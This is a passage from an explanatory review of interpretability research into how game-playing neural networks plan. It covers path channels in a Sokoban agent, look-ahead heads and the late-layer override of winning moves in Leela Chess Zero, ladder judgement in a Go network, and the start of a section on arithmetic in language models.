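The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels hold a move that the network has already chosen, but they confirm how the plan reaches the output. For box movements, the channels do only slightly better than the probes, and the margins of error overlap. They do clearly better for the agent's own movements, although nearly half of those edits still fail. This is partly because the test included steps where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels don't affect its move during a push.

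These findings come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starts, labelled their channels automatically by how well each one predicted later moves, and again found path channels and extension kernels. The first network is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, though all five share the same design and play the same game.

### Making the network plan further

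The account also helped the researchers fix a failure. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Its layers apply the same weights to every square, so they can run on a board of any size, but its output stage can't. On larger boards, the researchers replaced the output stage with a small probe that predicts the next action with 77.9% accuracy. The network solved the 20 × 20 version of the level with the dead end but failed on the 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 versions.

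This happened because activations in the path channels weakened as a route grew, and after 10 to 15 squares the network could extend it no further. The weights never had to support longer segments on a 10 × 10 board. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.2 the kernels that update the hidden state, the network solved the 40 × 40 version. The same change raised the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25.

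The main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40 × 40 level, but the appendix reports success with 1.2. At 1.4, the appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere change chaotically. Too much amplification apparently stops the network from abandoning a bad route.

It is impressive that reading the plan led to a repair, but the experiment doesn't show that the extension kernels alone determine how far the network can plan. The researchers scaled all the kernels that carry the hidden state, including those of channels unrelated to paths. When they scaled only the kernels of the path channels, the result was worse. The experiment does support the diagnosis that the plan fades with distance.

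### How far this resembles a model and a value function

A conventional planning program has a transition model, which takes a position and an action and returns the next position. The extension kernels contain part of such a model. They encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the negative signals at walls and targets prevent most impossible continuations.

But the kernels describe the path of one box, and the account does not show that the network builds a complete picture of the board as it would look several moves later. This matters because pushing one box can open or block the way for another. The network starts erasing completed steps only when it receives the new image of the board, so the erasing does not show that it predicts the next position, although a June 2025 version of the paper suggested that it did.

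A planning program also needs a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a position or a plan. Activation strength in the path channels plays a similar role. A dead end weakens the activations along the route that leads to it, and when two routes compete, the network keeps the one with the stronger activations.

The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it should prefer the shorter of two working routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and one of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one, even though its six extra pushes would lose the agent another 0.6 points. Both routes were extended to the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation because its extension ran in a straight line. When the longer route started three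 squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

On this evidence, the path channels do not encode a penalty for each step. The agent usually takes short routes because routes grow one square at a time, so a shorter one normally connects first and then suppresses the others. Activation strength therefore reflects how a route was built as well as how good it is. The network has a separate output that predicts reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it counts the active squares in the path channels, which would take route length into account. In this test, at least, that output did not affect the choice of route.

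Taufeeque and colleagues have become more cautious in their wording. The June 2025 version of their paper describes the kernels as a transition model and the activations as the analogue of a value function, and it calls the agent a mesa-optimizer. The abstract published for ICLR 2026 refers to "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm", and does not mention a value function. The slides for the talk use the hedged phrase "sort of a value function" but keep the mesa-optimizer claim. The ICLR abstract fits the evidence better.

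### What the account leaves out

Twenty-one channels are unlabelled, and some of the labelled ones are only roughly understood. Many descriptions in the notes on individual channels are marked as unclear. Two channels seem to track time.

Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The account explains how each box gets a route but not how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Small changes that should make no difference, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle's shape, can also change which route the network chooses, sometimes for the worse.

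Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban by reward alone learn the same procedure, but they make no such prediction for other designs or other games. Path channels suit a network that updates every square many times before each move, so a transformer that must choose its move in a single pass may well learn something different.

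## Chess: look-ahead in a single pass through the network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The tree search is a conventional program that explores many possible continuations and evaluates the positions they lead to. The network also plays strong chess without the search. It takes one position and outputs a probability for each possible move after a single pass through its 15 layers. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it can't keep working on the same position over several ticks, so any look-ahead has to happen within those layers.

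Researchers switch off the tree search to study the network alone. Programmers wrote the search, so how it looks ahead is already known. The open question is whether the network learned to do anything similar during training.

### The network and its training

There is some reason to expect that the network has learned to look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues describe how Leela's training games are produced. The engine plays against itself, and a tree search chooses every move. The network's policy output guides which moves the search explores, and its value output predicts the game's result from each position the search reaches. The policy network then learns to predict the search's choices. In the games that *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used to train a newer Leela network, the search had examined 600 positions for each move. The network has to approximate the result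 of that search in one pass. Look-ahead would help, but so would many good heuristics.

Jenner and colleagues studied a version with 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, 768 numbers per square in the residual stream, and 24 attention heads per layer, or 360 in total. Every square can attend to every other. The network scores a move using only the final activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves might also be stored on the squares of those moves.

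The original network receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further to work from the current position alone, so that they could change a position without inventing a history for it. The retrained network was as strong as the original.

A program that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network alone reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best human players. Newer networks are stronger. The 191-million-parameter network of Monroe and colleagues solves 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles just by choosing its most probable move.

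### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Even human players judge many positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where calculation should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next turn is the third.

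They then discarded most of the puzzles with the help of Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

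The filter left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. According to Jenner and colleagues' post about the work, results on the unfiltered puzzles had been noisy and often small, and filtering immediately made them cleaner.

They used the weak network again to make the corrupted positions for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept variants in which Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's rating of that move hardly dropped. They also dropped variants that clearly improved the player's position, since these often allowed a better move, such as taking a free queen. From the rest, they chose the variant that changed the weak network's output least. The corrupted position therefore differs from the original in a detail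 that affects Leela's output but has little effect on simpler heuristics.

### One puzzle through the layers

In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the file in front of the king, and White checkmates by moving the rook from d4 to h4.

The corrupted version differs on h6. This square lies between h4 and the king, so a piece there would block the rook's check. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the corrupted run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much Leela's preference for the knight move fell. The most important square changed with depth:

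| Layers | Square with the largest effect | Role of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The two positions differ here |
| Middle | h4 | The rook will land here on the third move |
| Late | g6 | The knight lands here on the first move |

The early and late results follow from the design of the network. At the input, only h6 differs, and at the output, the score for the knight move depends directly on g6. Nothing in the design makes h4 important, since the rook isn't there yet and the square has no direct role in the score for the knight move.

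The same pattern held on average over all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it compares one square chosen in advance with whichever of 61 others had the largest effect.

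### Heads that connect present and future moves

If the information on h4 affects the choice of the knight move, some part of the network must carry that information to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched each of the 360 attention heads separately, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

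They then set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

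Other heads mostly attend along the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece will do after it makes the third move. With a rook on h4, for example, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack.

To test this, they blocked the attention heads for the relevant piece type from moving any information out of the third move's target square, except to the square the piece came from. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move. In 60% of these, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

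### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe that Jenner and colleagues trained to predict the third move is structured like an attention head. It compares the activations on the first move's target square with those on every other square and predicts the best match as the third move's target. A second probe of the same form predicts the square that the piece will leave. Accuracy on the target square mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the random network.

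The puzzles all have one clear continuation, which makes the third move easier to predict. It is harder to show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the podcast host Filan that removing the probe's direction from the activations often spoils the network's play, but that random changes can do similar damage. Jenner and colleagues also had not shown that adding a probe's direction could make Leela choose a different move. The Sokoban studies went further by editing the decoded plan to send the agent along a chosen route.

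### Where the effects are weak

In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. In the unfiltered puzzles, this share was 47%. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the other 17% separately, nearly all the effects were weaker, so the clearest evidence comes from sacrifices. For L12H12, removing the 4,095 other weights did more harm than removing the single one, the reverse of the result for the full set.

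Some puzzles showed no effect. Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur but are not very consistent, and that this is a good reason for some scepticism. The mechanisms seem to be much rarer in random positions, although Jenner had only observed this informally. Jenner guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, but that it often makes no difference because heuristics already give the right move.

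The patching results also showed no special importance for the target square of the opponent's reply when that square differed from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that disrupting the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. In a puzzle of type 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another, as in the example with the knight and rook. For five-move puzzles, the effect of patching the fifth move's target depended strongly on the last three digits:

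| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| Two on one square, then one elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| Three different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| One move, then two on another square | 11233 | Weak |

L12H12 roughly followed the same rule. In puzzles of type 11223, it carried information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's. It responded to similar patterns whether they occurred in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, with some exceptions, such as type 12334. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in lines that didn't.

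The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the move only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. Cruz places it near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, so the network represents them in some form, even though patching them had no clear direct effect.

### More than one line

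Search requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one. Jenner described to Filan an informal test on a few hand-made puzzles in which either of two moves starts a checkmate. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the researchers disrupted one of the two moves, but fell when they disrupted both. They never turned this into a systematic experiment.

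Cruz used about 600 puzzles, all that remained after strictly filtering four million. In each puzzle, Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each, and both led to clear continuations on different squares. Patching the target square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. The attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information within each line separately.

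Some of this is expected because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others. The more useful finding is that disrupting a line's third move weakens its first move even when the network gives another line just as much weight. If the network scores two lines partly by where they lead and the output favours the higher score, that would be a shallow form of search. But the effects were modest and the samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each type Cruz analysed.

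In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in BT4, a larger Leela network. They approximated its attention and MLP layers with sparse features, like those in the maze networks, and switched features off to measure their influence on a move. They then listed the 100 most influential features for each of the two leading moves. On average, only 7% of the features on either list were on both. When the network was confident in its first choice, the overlap was 1.6%.

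They also traced a mate in two with the same moves, knight to g6 and rook to h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a feature in one of the last layers carried this information back to g6. This supports the earlier account in a second network and describes the steps in more detail, but only for a single position.

### The objection: patterns that span several moves

When Jenner and colleagues presented their results on the forum LessWrong, the commenter p.b. argued that none of them required look-ahead, because the network could have memorised patterns that span several moves. For example, it might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8 and can't go to g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on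 g2 guards h4.

A network like this would also need information about whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would harm it too, and a probe could find the rook's move. In p.b.'s view, real look-ahead obtains this information differently, by combining move prediction with an assessment of the resulting positions. It should therefore also work for combinations that never occurred in training, where a stored pattern would fail.

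Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network could learn the pattern only on these exact squares, or also learn its mirror image on the other side of the board. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture on g6, which would also apply when other pieces land there. Further steps like these lead gradually to a general procedure. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads seem to work across a broad range of positions.

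p.b. proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate. The researchers would remove one tactical idea from the checkmate examples but leave it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could still follow its own moves to the end and recognise the mate, whereas p.b. expected a pattern-matcher to fail. Jenner thought that even this result would be hard to read, because the outcome would depend on how broad the missing idea was and how much computation the two outputs shared.

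### A test on composed problems

p.b. later ran a different test that needed no new training. Leela's value output estimates the chances of winning, so if the network chooses the right first move because it has found a forced mate, this estimate should be high. p.b. collected 193,704 chess compositions, which are problems that people invent to be difficult and surprising. After checking the solutions with the engine Stockfish and keeping only problems with a single winning move, p.b. had 1,895 left. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves, counted in the usual way, with one move by each side.

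Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, although deeper mates should be harder for a player who calculates. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% for those it missed. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the average estimate fell to zero even on problems that Leela solved. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's skill, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute.

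Jenner answered that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, which often got the first move right because the move looked natural. The weak-network filter was meant to exclude such lucky successes. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to complain that it selected problems on which networks do badly.

The result for depth says little about look-ahead. As p.b. noted, composers of short problems have fewer moves in which to surprise the solver, so the first move of a short problem is probably more surprising. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, the trend runs the other way. Lin and colleagues report the following accuracy for BT4 without tree search:

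| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

This decline doesn't prove look-ahead either. Longer patterns have more conditions and occur less often in training, so a network that relied on patterns would also do worse on them.

Leela's estimates of its winning chances are better evidence. A network that had found a forced mate should put its chances near 100%, so in most of the composed problems Leela apparently chose the right move without finding the mate. This is a good argument against a general ability to calculate, but Jenner and colleagues had not claimed one, and they tested only short lines with one obvious reply. A mate in nine takes 17 moves by their count, far more than the seven at which Cruz found only faint traces of look-ahead. Even short compositions often require a different answer to each of several defences.

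The patching experiments show that Leela uses information tied to a specific future move, but they can't show whether the network got it by working through the line or by matching a stored pattern. The shared attention heads make it unlikely that Leela stores a separate memory for every tactic, but it may still build its patterns from reusable parts. Cruz likewise could not tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner and p.b. ended up agreeing more than their titles suggest, since Jenner also expected that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns, and that look-ahead might account for only a small part of its strength.

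Both sides also chose positions that favour their case, so neither set of puzzles can show how much look-ahead contributes in an ordinary game. Sandmann and colleagues also found positions where late layers override a correct solution the network had already reached.

### Ladders in Go

An earlier study of the game of Go shows how a network can judge a long forced line without an obvious step-by-step calculation. Players surround and capture each other's stones. In a ladder, each move by the attacker threatens capture and forces a reply, so the stones form a staircase across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of space and loses all their stones in the ladder. If the defender already has a stone in the staircase's path, called a ladder breaker, the stones escape. A beginner can follow the staircase by eye, but ladders are notoriously difficult for Go programs.

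In 2023, a researcher examined how Leela Zero, a Go network separate from the chess network but trained in a similar way, processes ladders. It has 40 convolutional blocks with 256 channels each. As in the Sokoban agent, each channel is a map of the board. The researcher made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

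Most of this difference passes through a single channel. When the researcher copied channel 118 in the first five blocks from the position with the breaker into the position without it, the log probability of the move shifted by 79.9% of the full difference. Copying the next most important channel shifted it by 15.7%. The patch to channel 118 replaced 1,805 numbers, five for each of the board's 361 points.

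The judgement also forms early. Information in this network can travel at most two points per block in each direction, so in one example the breaker could not affect the ladder move before the fourth block. The channel already distinguished the two positions at about that depth, which was too early for the network to have played out the ladder and then examined the result.

However, the channel doesn't detect ladders. When the researcher moved one stone to remove the ladder from the board, the channel's activations stayed almost the same, although the network's preferred moves changed completely. Other parts of the network must therefore detect the ladder and combine that information with the signal about the breaker. The researcher traced this signal to 154 channels in the first four blocks, but these reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

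Several details suggest that the network learned a shortcut for familiar shapes. It has a separate mechanism for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run. It is also much less accurate on ladders when the staircase at the start is unusually short or long. The researcher attributes the poor accuracy on long staircases to the training games, in which players almost never play a ladder out.

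## Chess: when the network finds the right move and plays another

Most of the evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles the network solves, so it doesn't show whether look-ahead always determines the move. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) observed that later layers sometimes drop a puzzle's correct move after earlier layers have favoured it. In their expanded 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they investigate why and conclude that a learned algorithm can run normally inside a network without determining the output.

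### A chess player at every layer

In Leela, the logit lens reads off a preferred move at each layer. The method is simple to apply to most language models because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Leela also rescales the stream after every addition, so its output stage normally receives activations that have been through every rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and MLP outputs of the later layers to zero but kept the rescaling, then applied the normal output stage to all 64 squares. They also removed the constants that the later layers would have added. Keeping the rescaling constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

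They did not use the trained version of the lens because it is trained to match the network's final answer, and they wanted to study disagreement with that answer.

With this method, every layer becomes a chess player. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament in which each pair of players met 400 times and always made their top-ranked move. They number the 15 layers from 0 to 14. The ratings rose in three stages:

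| Stage | Layers | Rating before | Rating after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 to 5 | 351 | 993 | 642 |
| Middle | 6 to 10 | 993 | 1,082 | 89 |
| Late | 11 to 14 | 1,082 | 2,268 | 1,186 |

The last layer alone adds about 600 rating points. A player with that advantage scores about 97% against the weaker one, by the usual rating formula. The players also competed as bots on Lichess, where the full network reached ratings of 2,099 to 2,306, depending on the time limit, and layer 13 reached 1,482 to 1,637.

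Playing strength rises fairly steadily from layer to layer, but the preferred moves change erratically. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking in 10,000 positions from computer games. The typical correlation was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12. In GPT-2, the correlation rises almost in a straight line. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the winning knight move was the top choice after layer 6. A queen check ranked above it in layers 9 and 10, and a rook move did in layer 12, but the knight move finished with a probability of 87.5%.

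### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network ranks the correct first move highest after some earlier layer but not in its final answer. In their main example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, but the network's final choice is to retreat the queen to c8, which loses.

| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
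| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

In the first row, the capture already has a probability of 45.7% after a single layer, when the network can hardly have worked out a checkmate. Early layers seem to favour captures and checks in general, so the right move can get a high probability before the network has solved the puzzle. The rise at layer 12 is more interesting because that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues linked to look-ahead.

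Forgotten puzzles account for a large share of the network's failures. The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the published figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found the same kind of gap in other Leela networks with 10 or 15 layers and three different widths, but they ran their causal experiments on only one network.

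For those experiments, they filtered the Lichess puzzles with a weaker network, much as Jenner and colleagues had done. They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, so that it could finish the combination once the first move was played. The same filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player is at some point further behind in material than at the start. In 68.3%, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that is not a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

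Leela's value output usually doesn't support this choice. When Sandmann and colleagues compared the positions that result from different moves, the value output favored the one after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. The average winning chance it gives is only 21.6% at the puzzle position itself, but 75.6% after the correct move. In the queen example, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. Evaluating the later position is easier because the difficult move has already been played, so the 97.0% result doesn't mean that the network recognizes the win before it moves.

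Sandmann and colleagues averaged the estimated winning chances after every legal move, weighting each by the probability that the network gives the move. The result was 23.0%, close to the network's low first estimate of 21.6%. The value output therefore seems to account for the chance that the network will play something other than the right move. This makes Leela's low winning estimates in composed problems slightly weaker evidence against look-ahead.

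### Does look-ahead still run?

The network might get these puzzles wrong because its look-ahead fails on them. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three main tests, this time on the forgotten puzzles. They measured effects on the correct move, even though the network doesn't choose it.

Patching again had unusually large effects at the squares where the player's later moves land. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square did more harm to the correct move than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test.

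The second test removed L12H12's look-ahead weight, which connects the third move's target square to the first move's. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, much as it had in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen example, it reduced the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

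Cruz had linked four more heads to look-ahead. Two of them, L12H17 and L13H3, behaved like L12H12, while the other two, both in layer 11, had no visible effect.

Probes also did somewhat worse on the forgotten puzzles, predicting the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a randomly initialised network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the difference arises because those puzzles are harder to predict.

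These tests show that look-ahead is active, but an earlier layer might still have reached the correct move without it. Sandmann and colleagues examined this in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still led after layer 13. They removed attention weights and checked whether the correct move lost the lead at that layer:

| Weights removed | Correct move loses the lead |
|---|---|
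| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

The information can also travel by other routes, so 44.4% is a lower bound on how often the network needs look-ahead here. Nobody has shown that the leading move depended on look-ahead in the other cases. The correct move led after layer 13 in only 43.7% of all forgotten puzzles, so in most of them it had lost the lead before the last layer. Sandmann and colleagues write that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The evidence supports this for many forgotten puzzles, but not for all of them.

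### A preference for safe play

Since the network often replaces sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers have a learned preference for safety. They had no direct measure of how Leela represents safety, so they used scores from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine that evaluates positions with formulas written by programmers. Four of these scores measure the safety of the player's king, the opponent's threats, the player's threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king. Each is in hundredths of a pawn, and a higher score is always better for the player.

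For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a score c on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after move m − c now)

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 and 30% to a move that lowers it by 10. Its Δc for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

Across 10,000 ordinary positions, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This is only a correlation, and the shift could be a side effect of better play in general.

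To test whether the preference causes the forgetting, they changed it inside the network. They first calculated which small change in a layer's activations would most increase the full network's Δc for a given score. Averaging this over all squares and 10,000 positions from ordinary games gave a single direction v of length 1. They then steered the network by adding a multiple of this direction at every square:

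h′ = h + α · s · v

where h is the original activation, s is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α makes the network care less about the score.

The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its total from 88.6% to 92.5%. When the researchers chose the strength on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, the average was 92.4%, so the gain does not come from tuning the strength to the test puzzles. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, the same setting recovered 71.7%.

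As a control, they steered with 50 random directions and chose the strength for each in the same way. Three of the four safety-related scores did much better than the random directions at every layer. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers. Scores unrelated to safety also beat the random directions, but by a smaller margin and less consistently.

Steering might work simply because it makes captures and checks more likely, since 98.3% of the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how well each of 31 Stockfish scores distinguishes such moves from the alternatives. Scores that did this better also tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the safety-related scores still did clearly better than this relationship predicted, but own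 king safety, the most literal measure of safe play, did only slightly better.

The steering results are good evidence that the network plays these positions too cautiously, but weaker evidence that a specific safety preference overrides a finished solution. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, where there was no finished solution to restore. As the researchers acknowledge, puzzles also reward aggression more than ordinary games do. Stockfish's scores consider only the position immediately after a move, and Leela may distinguish safe from risky moves in some other way that correlates with those scores.

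### Where the override happens

Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, almost as high as the best late setting. For the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, Sandmann and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct move across the layers. It stayed close to its values without steering through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in the move's log odds came in the final layer. The early steering had therefore mainly weakened the final layer's effect on the correct move.

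The MLP in that layer also produces much larger outputs than those in earlier layers, which makes it a plausible place for the override. The researchers have causal evidence for the override, but not the third grade of evidence, an explanation of the weights. They have not identified the neurons or attention heads responsible, or shown how their weights lead the network to choose a safe move.

Lin and colleagues examined a similar failure in more detail in the larger Leela network BT4. White could checkmate in one move by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the mating move rose to 91.7%. When they instead left the pawn on the board and switched off the feature that detects it, the mating move rose to 90.6%.

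Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence in this position. The effect of the pawn feature is clear, but the later steps in their explanation are less certain, because changing the features involved moved the probabilities by only two to four percentage points. The explanation also covers a single position, which is unusual because BT4 normally finds almost every mate in one.

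### A failure of the network or of its objective?

Leela's policy network learns to match how often the tree search visits each move, not to solve puzzles. If the search also visited the safe move most often in these positions, the network would be matching its training target by favoring that move.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings from Leela's training. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned from a target that strongly favoured the solution. The researchers therefore call the override a failure of the network rather than of its training objective.

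They also found that layer 13 matched the search's visits better than the final layer did in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles. This result is less informative, because they had selected these puzzles for having a wrong final answer. Layer 13 was closer in only 7.3% of the solved puzzles, which they had selected for having a right final answer.

The test rules out the objective as the cause, but the training data may still contribute. Training reduces the average error over the positions in the data, and these positions most likely never occurred there. A preference for safety can improve most of a network's moves and still make it miss a rare winning sacrifice. The tournament ratings support this explanation, since the final layer makes the network far stronger overall.

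In normal use, Leela's tree search corrects most of these mistakes. The search also tries moves to which the policy network gives a low probability, though less often, and once it reaches the position after the sacrifice, the value output usually rates that position as winning for the player. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with one that takes its move probabilities from layer 13. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each engine plays the correct move. The search budget is the maximum number of positions the search can examine. With a budget of one, the engine plays the policy network's top choice.

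| Search budget | Final layer | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The override therefore mostly makes the full engine search longer. A network that answers without searching can't correct the override this way, and Sandmann and colleagues cite reports of language models whose late layers replace correct answers found in earlier ones.

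## Arithmetic and board games in language models

The modular-addition transformers, the Sokoban agent and Leela each learned a single task. General language models pick up arithmetic and board games while learning to predict text, so they may not have learned a single, simple procedure for either. They can also plan either within one pass through their layers, before outputting the next token, or by writing out their reasoning as text and reading it back. Evidence about one kind of planning is of little use for understanding the other.

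### Numbers on a helix

Circles suit modular addition because the numbers wrap around. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) also found circles in models doing ordinary addition, where the numbers don't wrap around. They tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. Each number is a single token, so the models don't have to combine digits.

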